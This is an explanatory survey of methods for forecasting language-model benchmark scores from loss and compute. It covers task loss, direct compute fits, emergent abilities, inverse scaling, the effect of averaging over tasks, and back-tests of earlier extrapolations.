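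The reason to use task loss is that it measures the probability a model gives to a benchmark's correct answers, which can differ between models with the same general loss. But it doesn't measure the probabilities of wrong answers, so it can improve without any gain in accuracy if a wrong answer gains more probability than the correct one.

Task loss requires an existing benchmark with correct answers, so a forecaster can't compute it for an ability that no test covers. It is easy to define when a model chooses among fixed answers, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, and the probability the model assigns to any one of them may be a poor predictor of whether its own program would work.

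The question format also affects whether small models can predict a larger model's score. Bhagia and colleagues scored each answer by the probability of its full text. When models instead had to pick a letter from A to D, the ladder models were too small to provide a usable curve, so the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter model's own training. Those forecasts came within half a point on MMLU, but nobody could have made them before the run began.

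Despite the argument for using task loss, it was not clearly better than general loss in these experiments. Across the eight benchmarks, forecasts through task loss missed by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for a 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 2.0 and 3.5 for forecasts through general loss on web text. Most of that difference came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, where task loss missed by 8 to 11 points and general loss by less than 3. Task loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss, because web text may resemble these benchmarks more than it resembles a new task in another field.

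### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI made two of the best-known early forecasts, both for GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The first, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, predicted the model's loss but did not convert it into a score. The second predicted performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models' average log pass rate and extrapolated it to GPT-4. This forecast predicted performance directly from compute, so its success is not evidence that loss can be converted into scores. Some individual problems also got harder for larger models, even though the average improved smoothly.

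*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used two curves to predict benchmark scores for its 405-billion-parameter model. Meta fitted the first, from compute to task loss, to models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters. It fitted the second, a sigmoid from task loss to benchmark score, to these models and to the older Llama 2 family, which had used more compute. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and different training data, both of which can shift such a curve, but they supplied points much closer to the target model.

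The table gives the ratio between each target's compute and that of the largest run used to fit the curve. For Llama 3, the ratio applies only to the first curve.

| Target | What the forecast covered | Target's compute relative to the largest fitted run | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Loss on internal code | At least 10,000 times | Very small, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4 | Average log pass rate on HumanEval | About 1,000 times | Small, by OpenAI's account |
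| 6.9-billion-parameter models on three datasets | Average error rate on 17 tasks | 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 3,800 times | Slight underestimate |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Eight benchmarks | 80 times | 0.6 to 10.4 points, average 3.8 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Eight benchmarks | 200 times | 0.3 to 11.1 points, average 4.2 |
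| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | Eight benchmarks | 590 times | Under 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, larger overall |

The longest extrapolations come from the companies that trained the models, and each covers one quantity. The Llama 3 forecast is for ARC-Challenge alone, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the error in words rather than points. The OLMo 2 forecasts are more informative because they cover eight benchmarks and include the failures. On ARC-Challenge, the Llama 3 forecast was close, but the OLMo 2 forecasts missed by more than 10 points over a much shorter extrapolation, so one accurate forecast on a benchmark does not mean that benchmark is predictable.

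Bhagia and colleagues looked for a warning sign that forecasters could check in advance by measuring how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in the conversion from task loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 over ten benchmarks. Much of that correlation may depend on Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error, but the check takes almost no extra compute.

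### From compute straight to a score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that a second curve only adds error and that forecasters should skip the loss. For models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they propose

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

where C is training compute and Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Suppose a model has a rescaled accuracy of 0.60 and α is 0.15. Then −ln(Q) is 0.51, ten times the compute reduces it to 0.36, and the predicted accuracy is 0.70.

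They tested the formula on 12 benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The largest model they predicted used 6.7 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the formula. The predictions missed by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. These errors are smaller than those in the OLMo 2 results, but the predictions covered a much smaller jump in compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method needs small models that can already do some of the task.

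Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about fitting a single curve, because their predictions missed by more than 30 points on average when they merged their two formulas into one. The two results are compatible. The merged formula had seven constants to fit from 16 finished models, and on one benchmark the fit failed completely, whereas the Apple formula has only two constants. It avoids a third by assuming that accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute, which can't be exactly right for a benchmark with mislabeled questions. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling for that case.

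A direct fit lacks some of the advantages of using loss. The curve holds for only one training recipe, so a change in the data requires new runs. A direct fit also lacks the early warning that forecasters get from watching the loss during training, which can show that a run is going worse than planned before the scores do.

### Adding what the average leaves out

Other researchers keep the loss but stop treating every token equally. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, give each token a weight that reflects how much it matters for a particular ability:

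C = −(1/n) × Σ w_i × ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−α × (C − β)))

Here n is the number of characters in the text, w_i is the weight of token i, and g is the score from guessing. If every weight is 1, C is the ordinary loss per character. A language model with an added scoring layer produces the weights. Training alternates between fitting α and β to the scores of known models and adjusting the scoring layer to reduce the remaining error.

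Ge and colleagues tried this on more than 50 open models and six benchmarks, fitting on the smaller models in each family and testing on larger ones. They report a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points. The method needs only 550 examples of text, but those examples come from the benchmarks, and learning the weights requires the benchmark scores of many other models. It therefore has the same main drawback as task loss. In a second experiment, they predicted the scores of their own models with a different mix of training data. The fit included early checkpoints from the series they were predicting, so this was not a forecast from other models alone.

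In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed formula with a small neural network. Its inputs are the probabilities a model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text and the model's benchmark scores so far. They trained it on 144 public training runs, then gave it the first 20% of new runs and had it predict the scores in the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, which have the same S shape as the sigmoid above.

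Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But the curves were also at a disadvantage because each task had a single curve for models trained on 24 different datasets, and a careful forecaster would fit one per dataset.

Most of the network's gain over the logistic curves seems to come from the early scores rather than from the losses. On the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues report separately, the average miss was 3.6 points for the logistic curves, 2.1 for a version of the network given only the early scores, and 1.8 for the full network. A version given early scores and average probabilities did worse than the scores-only version on eight of the ten, which is good evidence that averaging discards useful information. Relying on early scores also means that the method can forecast only runs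 that are already under way.

The network also gives a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and in tests the range did so 77.6% of the time. This is a practical advantage over the usual fitted curve, which gives a single number.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model follows an expert's written solution. The model reads the solution, and at each token the researchers record quantities such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They average these with weights that emphasise features such as rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. Ten quantities and eight weightings give 80 candidate measures, and the researchers pick the one that extrapolates best within the early part of the run. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow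 the solution, so these measures can improve while the benchmark score remains at chance.

They tested this on one training run of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Predictions from the new measure were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for general loss and 5.5 for compute. The new measure was best on five benchmarks, general loss on three and compute on two. On HellaSwag, the curve based on loss fitted the early checkpoints well but still missed the final score by 9 points.

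General loss did even worse at ranking unrelated models. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 models from six families on hard reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlation with the true scores was 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.81 for a combination of their measures. They chose the combination using other benchmarks, so the test is fair, although 18 models is a small sample. The forecasting result is narrower still, because it comes from a single run of one model on benchmarks that do not require long reasoning. Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves also hold across model sizes.

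### How an error in the loss affects the score

When a forecast goes through a loss, an error in the loss carries over into the score, and its effect depends on how steep the curve is at that point. Take a test with four options per question and suppose that

score = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(10 × (L₀ − L))

where σ is the sigmoid, L is the task loss in nats and L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve. The slope is 7.5 × σ × (1 − σ) per nat, which reaches its maximum of 1.875 when σ is one half. An error of 0.02 nats then shifts the score by 0.0375, or nearly 4 points.

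| True score | Shift caused by an error of 0.02 nats |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 2.4 points |
| 62.5% | 3.8 points |
| 85% | 2.4 points |
| 97% | 0.6 points |

An error of 0.02 nats is small for a loss forecast. At Chinchilla's scale, it is slightly less than the improvement in general loss from doubling the compute. Benchmark scores change little with loss near the ceiling or near chance, so a forecast in either range can look impressive even if the predicted loss was somewhat wrong. Scores in the middle of the range are a harder test of a method.

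Benchmarks also differ in how sharply their scores change with loss. In the fits by Bhagia and colleagues, an error of 0.02 bits per byte moves the HellaSwag score by up to 4.7 points, but the CommonsenseQA score by no more than 1 point. They also tried a version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. Its true value predicted accuracy better, but it varied so little between weak and strong models that small errors in predicting it led to large errors in the predicted score. For the 13-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, a 4.7% error in this loss led to a 19.5% error in the score.

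The curve from loss to score adds its own error. If it typically misses by 3 points and the error in the loss contributes another 3.8, the combined error is typically about 4.8 points, provided the two are independent. In any one forecast, the two errors may add up or cancel. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on Social IQa, Bhagia and colleagues found that the sigmoid missed the score by 4.7% when given the true task loss but by 2.0% when given the predicted loss, because the two errors happened to be in opposite directions. A forecaster therefore has to check each curve separately to judge a two-curve method.

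The upper end of the sigmoid is another weak point, because small models rarely score high enough to show where it levels off. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with a loss of zero and a perfect score. This keeps the fit from breaking down, but the added point is assumed rather than measured.

### Why long extrapolations drift apart

Even if loss follows a power law with a floor (the irreducible loss) at every scale, a long extrapolation can still fail, because small experiments do not reveal where the floor is. Lourie and colleagues showed this by fitting the same scaling law several times to independent samples of runs. Each fit used 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

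 The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

Two invented curves, 1.70 + 1.30/C^0.100 and 1.85 + 1.15/C^0.117, show how this happens. C is compute relative to the smallest run. Suppose the experiments cover C from 1 to 100.

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.70 | Loss with a floor of 1.85 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
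| 10 | 2.733 | 2.728 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 2.520 | 2.521 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.218 | 2.241 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.027 | 2.078 | 0.052 |

Within the range of the experiments, a curve with a higher floor and a faster decline looks almost the same as one with a lower floor and a slower decline. The curves never differ there by more than about 0.005 nats, which ordinary variation between runs can easily hide. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest experiment, the gap is 0.052 nats. If the task loss differed by that much, the predicted score on the four-option test would differ by up to 10 points. With unlimited compute, the gap grows to 0.15 nats.

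Task-loss curves have the same weakness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.00 for CommonsenseQA, which implies that a large enough model would be certain of every correct answer. Their curve underestimated the task loss by 11.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 18.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model. A floor that was too low would produce such errors, but so could other faults in the fit.

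According to Lourie and colleagues, estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve begins to level off, and small models are far from that point. They reduced the problem in their experiments by lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which cut the squared error on a held-out larger size by 98%. They also recommend using a few widely separated model sizes rather than many similar ones, because sizes near the middle of the range do little to determine the slope.

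## Why do some scores jump, stall or fall while the loss falls smoothly?

The formulas that convert loss into a score assume that the score improves steadily as the loss falls, but on many individual tasks it doesn't. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against loss on 46 tasks, using the training runs of Gadre and colleagues. They found that scores improved predictably on only 18 tasks (39%), and they sorted the other 28 into five groups. The table defines each group and gives some examples from other research.

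| Pattern | What the score does as the loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, with little scatter around the trend | CommonsenseQA in one of two studies |
| Inverse | Falls | TruthfulQA among early models |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | CommonsenseQA in the other study |
| Noisy | Rises, with a lot of scatter | Tests with few questions |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) in one of two studies |
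| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | MMLU, at least in its flat start and later rise |

CommonsenseQA appears twice because the same task can behave differently in two studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that also appear in DataDecide, a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues, and measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on the same web text. On CommonsenseQA, the DataDecide models followed a clear trend, while scores in the runs by Gadre and colleagues went up and down. The studies differed in network details, prompts and the number of answer options, and any of these could be responsible. BoolQ showed no clear trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in the runs by Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and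 amount of scatter.

Some irregularities come from software errors. One version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used listed wrong answers as correct for Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left that task out of their comparison.

The 39% figure is only a rough guide to how common the problem is. Lourie, Hu and Cho classified the curves by informal definitions and acknowledge that others might disagree about particular cases. Their data come from two studies of small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters in one and 1 billion in the other. A task that is too hard for such models will look trendless even if larger models improve on it steadily. The data also cover only 46 tasks. If these were a random sample of all benchmarks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 53%.

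### Short tests and rival wrong answers

Part of the irregularity is sampling error. On a test with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If one model is truly 3 points better than another and their errors are independent, it will still score lower about a third of the time. With 10,000 questions, this would almost never happen.

Multiple-choice questions have a second source of irregularity, which longer tests don't remove. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which task loss leaves out. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each of the other options 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them the remaining 0.6.

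This can make a score go up and down while the loss improves. The table shows three invented models answering the same question. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because it also gives some probability to text that isn't among the options.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two wrong answers together | Loss on the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
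| Small | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.22 | Right |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.20 | Right |

The medium model has learned enough about the subject to make both the right answer and a plausible wrong one more likely, but not enough to distinguish between them. Real models seem to behave similarly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but the relationship is loose. Among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of a wrong answer could differ by several orders of magnitude.

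To measure how much this reduces predictability, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' results and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the result was the log probability of the right answer. When they instead divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, so that the result also depended on the wrong answers, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The correlations weakened in the same order in at least 82% of their comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistical measures.

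A graded score does not solve this problem. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. It changes smoothly, but it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did not restore the lost correlation.

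The problem remains when scores are averaged over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on every four-option question. It scores 100% if it always spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, and 0% if it always puts it all on one of them. The average probability of a wrong option is 0.2 in both cases, so even a perfect forecast of that average would not determine the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question instead. They offer preliminary evidence that this might work, but have not shown that the predictions hold for larger models.

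### When every step has to be right

Tasks with long answers can produce sudden jumps in a different way. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with the same probability, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then the per-step probability raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | Loss per step (nats) | Correct answers |
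|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

When a problem has ten steps and all of them must be right, going from 50% to 70% success per step is a large improvement, but it adds less than 3 points to the score. Going from 90% to 95% adds 25 points. A short test exaggerates the contrast. On 200 such problems, a model with 50% success per step would probably get none right, so it would score the same as a model that could do nothing.

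The arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model never corrects a mistake, so it only approximates what real models do, but the general pattern does appear in practice. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, scores tended to rise gradually on tasks that mainly required knowledge or memorisation, and suddenly on tasks that involved several steps or a strict scoring rule.

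In this case a scoring rule that gives partial credit for each correct step can help a forecaster, because it would clearly show the improvement from 50% to 70%. The forecaster could extrapolate the per-step success rate and calculate the final score from it, but a small error in the rate leads to a large error in the score. If the forecast for a future model is 95% per step and the true rate is 93%, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 48%.

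### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave sudden improvements their usual name, "emergent abilities". It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

Two objections followed. The first was that parameter count is the wrong measure, because a small model trained on more and better text can outperform a much larger one. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute. The second came from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which argued that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Accuracy and exact match are all-or-nothing, so they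 can make steady improvement look like a leap, as in the ten-step example.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University responded to both objections in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They defined emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. To test whether such abilities exist, they trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and design.

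Three of the models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Du and colleagues tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. On eight of these, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores climbed.

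Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on those four benchmarks. A forecaster with data from only these 28 models would have had good trends for eight tasks but no trend to extrapolate for the other four.

Du and colleagues think the difference lies in how hard the tasks are. RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, uses multiple choice and worked examples just as MMLU does, yet its scores rose from the start, so the format alone can't explain the difference. RACE provides a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many subjects.

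To test the objection about metrics, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded measures. The probability of the right option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but not because the models knew any answers. A model that knows nothing does best on average by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25, which scores 0.75. If it instead gives a random option 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, its average score is 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by learning to stop favouring options without reason. Du and colleagues report that the Brier score got no better than 0.75 before the threshold.

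This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not cause every jump, but the graded measures covered only two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. The scoring rule seems most likely to matter on GSM8K, which they did not cover, because each problem takes several steps and only the final answer counts.

The threshold on MMLU may also depend on the question format. Bhagia and colleagues got a usable curve from small models with full-text answers but not with letters. If Du and colleagues scored letters, as is usual on MMLU, part of the flat stretch could be due to models not having learned to link letters to answers yet. A graded score on the letters would be flat for the same reason.

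Later research supports parts of both positions. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also co-wrote the work on wrong answers, which found that a continuous metric such as the Brier score is not enough to make performance predictable. But they still attribute the unpredictability to how researchers calculate the score. In their 2026 review of the evidence, Lourie and colleagues conclude that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregular scaling without eliminating it.

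The best recent evidence for smooth scaling comes from Krajewski and colleagues, who fit accuracy directly to compute. They left out runs close to chance, so their results suggest only that accuracy often improves smoothly once a model has begun to succeed at a task. The dispute over emergence is mainly about when a model will begin to succeed.

Whether any measurement gives advance warning matters more to a forecaster than whether something abrupt happens inside the model. The measures that Patel and colleagues built from expert solutions can improve while the benchmark score is still at chance, so there is sometimes a trend to extrapolate even when the score is flat. But a forecaster has to find such a measure for each task and show that improvement on it leads to later success.

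### What a loss threshold can predict

Du and colleagues write the relationship for an emergent ability as

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. Combined with a scaling law, this gives the model size at which the ability should appear. If the number of training tokens is fixed and the loss follows E + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, E is the part of the loss that a larger model cannot remove and N₀ and α are fitted constants, then the ability appears once

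N ≥ N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α).

The result is sensitive to the threshold. With invented values of E = 1.7 and α = 0.34, a threshold of 2.2 nats requires the reducible part of the loss to fall to 0.5. A threshold of 2.0 nats requires it to fall to 0.3, which takes a model 4.5 times as large.

The formula is therefore useful only to someone who already knows the threshold, and so far the only way to find it has been to train a model that crosses it. A developer who has done this once can predict when a cheaper or differently sized model trained on the same data will begin to succeed. The results from Du and colleagues support this use, since their three large models began to score above chance at about the same loss despite a twentyfold difference in size. The threshold doesn't carry over to other data or tokenizers, because those change the loss itself. It also can't be used to predict abilities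 that no model has yet shown. Du and colleagues say that further thresholds may or may not exist at larger scales.

### Scores that fell as models grew

In 2022 and 2023, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks that showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse on them. Most of these declines did not last. PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, used about five times as much training compute as the largest models in the contest. Across PaLM's range of sizes, scores fell and then rose again on six of the eleven prize tasks, rose throughout on one, and still fell steadily on four.

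A score that falls and then recovers shows U-shaped scaling. Scores on the invented question with the small, medium and large models follow this pattern because the medium model has learned enough to pick the tempting answer, and the large model has learned enough to reject it. Other causes are possible, and a decline can persist if the training text favours the wrong answer, as with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

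These reversals can mislead forecasters because scores could fall quite regularly across small models and then rise in larger ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho call such turning points structural breaks, meaning that a formula fitted to one part of the curve doesn't fit the next. More data from before the break makes the fit more precise without making the forecast more accurate. Hu and colleagues cite this variety of behaviour as a major obstacle to extrapolation and a reason to use a neural network instead of a fixed formula.

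### Why averages are easier to forecast

An average over many tasks usually changes more smoothly than the individual task scores. For example, Gadre and colleagues accurately forecast an average error rate using the same training runs in which only 39% of tasks improved predictably.

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tested this with older models whose scores were already known. Epoch AI collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to score using only the weaker models, and checked the curve's predictions against the stronger models' scores.

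David Owen (2024) predicted benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The predictions for individual tasks were still clearly better than chance.

Epoch AI found that scores on more than half of the individual tasks could be predicted with an error below 10%, while errors on a minority were far larger. If the 10% figure is in the same units as the 18-point average and describes the same tests, the errors on the remaining tasks averaged at least 26 points. Multiple-choice tasks were especially prone to large errors, as one would expect from the work on wrong answers.

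Averages are easier to forecast partly because errors cancel. If the forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 18 points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average misses by about 3.6 points. In practice, the errors are partly shared, because a model that turns out worse than expected tends to do worse on many tasks at once. Averaging cannot remove the shared part.

Averaging also smooths out jumps that happen at different losses. Ten tasks might each jump from 0% to 100%, the first at a loss of 3.0 nats, the next at 2.9, and so on down to 2.1. No single task's score could be extrapolated, but the average would rise by 10 points for every 0.1 nats the loss fell. This works only if the jumps are spread out. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on four benchmarks rose above chance at about the same loss, so their average would have had a threshold too. An average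 over several tests of similar difficulty may therefore be no easier to forecast than one of them.

Epoch AI found that even predictions of average scores were poor when the fit included only low-scoring models and a steep rise lay ahead, and that errors grew with the distance of the extrapolation. Epoch AI estimated loss from a scaling law rather than measuring it on a common text, so the back-tests support forecasts of average scores from model size and data, with loss as an intermediate step, more directly than forecasts from measured loss.

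### What an average hides

A forecaster who predicts only averages can't say which tasks a model will be able to do. If an average over 50 tasks rises by 2 points, every task may have improved by 2 points, or one may have gone from 0% to 100% while the others stayed the same. The second case matters much more if that one task is finding security flaws in software.

An average can also hide falling scores. If scores on half the tasks rise by 10 points and scores on the other half fall by 10, the average stays the same, and a forecaster might conclude that the model has stopped changing. The same thing can happen within one benchmark when scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Plotting the easy and hard questions separately may then reveal a trend that the total score hides.

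The choice of tasks also affects the average. If small models can already do most of the tasks, the average will follow a smooth curve but provide little information about abilities that have yet to appear. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which a small model already beat chance, which excluded most breakthrough tasks. Predicting such an average well is weak evidence that the same method would have anticipated a new ability.

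Forecasters can still predict the score on a single task, but with a much wider range. The average error is 18 points over a tenfold increase in compute, so a prediction of 60% is compatible with a score of 42% or 78%, and the largest errors are well beyond that. The range should be narrower if scores on the task have already risen steadily across several models in the same test setup. If every model so far has scored at chance, those scores can't be used to estimate when that will change.

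## How have long-range forecasts built on loss fared?

Forecasts of average benchmark scores have held up fairly well over a few years and a few models. In 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated scores from GPT-3's loss, and he later compared his curves with three newer models. Nobody can yet check the more ambitious forecasts. Barnett and Besiroglu, working with Epoch AI, used loss to estimate how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Critics have examined the assumptions behind this estimate, and simple arithmetic shows how much the estimate changes when those assumptions change.

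### Finnveden's extrapolations from GPT-3

OpenAI had published benchmark scores for eight versions of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small versions unusually good for their size, so a curve of score against size would have underestimated the gains from increasing model size and training text together. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against loss on GPT-3's validation text, which assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities, whatever their size.

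He sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and his estimate of the best possible score as 1. As the loss fell, scores in most categories improved at similar rates. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat at first and then rose steeply. On ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, only the largest version had begun to improve.

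Finnveden then extended the curves and converted loss into compute with OpenAI's 2020 scaling law. His median estimate was that near-best scores would take 100,000 to a million times more compute and cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the prices of the time. He lowered the estimate about tenfold to allow for better software and possible data shortages.

As new models appeared, he added them to the graph.

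| Model | Curves fitted to | Information about its training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | GPT-3 | 540 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens | On trend |
| PaLM-2 | GPT-3 and PaLM | Leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens | Between the predictions for a low and a high estimate of its compute |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3 and PaLM | An outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations | On trend |

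The averages again hid errors in both directions. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden found PaLM above the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and below it on trivia, on completing passages and on working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC-Challenge and matched it on HellaSwag. It fell short on WinoGrande, another pronoun test, and on DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic.

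The GPT-4 result is a weak test because OpenAI had reported scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the series. Models were already close to the ceiling on those four, so even a poor forecast could not have missed by much. Finnveden also thought GPT-4 should have beaten the trend because developers had improved their algorithms since GPT-3 and had fine-tuned the model, so he saw the average as possibly a little disappointing.

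The comparison is also weaker evidence about loss than it appears from the graph, because Finnveden had no measured loss for the new models. Google did not report one for PaLM, so he inferred it from the model's size and data. For GPT-4, he used the estimate of its compute and assumed that OpenAI had split it between parameters and tokens as efficiently as the Chinchilla formula allows. With the 2022 constants, this gives a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats. If the compute estimate were wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, the loss would be between 0.12 and 0.15 nats.

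For GPT-4, then, the horizontal axis was compute on another scale. Two models trained with the same compute would have appeared at the same point on that axis, even if one had a much lower loss. The back-test supports a link between compute and average scores over the eightfold increase in compute from PaLM to GPT-4. It doesn't show whether knowing GPT-4's true loss would have improved the forecast.

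Changing the scaling law also changed the forecast without any new benchmark results. In 2023 Finnveden replaced the 2020 law with the Chinchilla formula, under which a given loss takes less compute, and the same scores then implied faster progress. The Chinchilla results had the opposite effect on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* forecast. Her report had estimated the size of a transformative model partly from the brain, and the new results implied that a model of a given size needs more text. In the discussion of *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden calculated that this raised the median compute in that part of Cotra's forecast by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 300.

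Switching from the 2020 law to the Chinchilla law was awkward because the two describe losses on different text. Finnveden used the 2020 law to convert each GPT-3 model's loss into a model size and an amount of data, then put those numbers into the Chinchilla formula. Using the models' actual sizes and data would have changed their equivalent compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. So even the points that began as measured losses depended on two fitted formulas.

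### From loss to a judge who can't tell the difference

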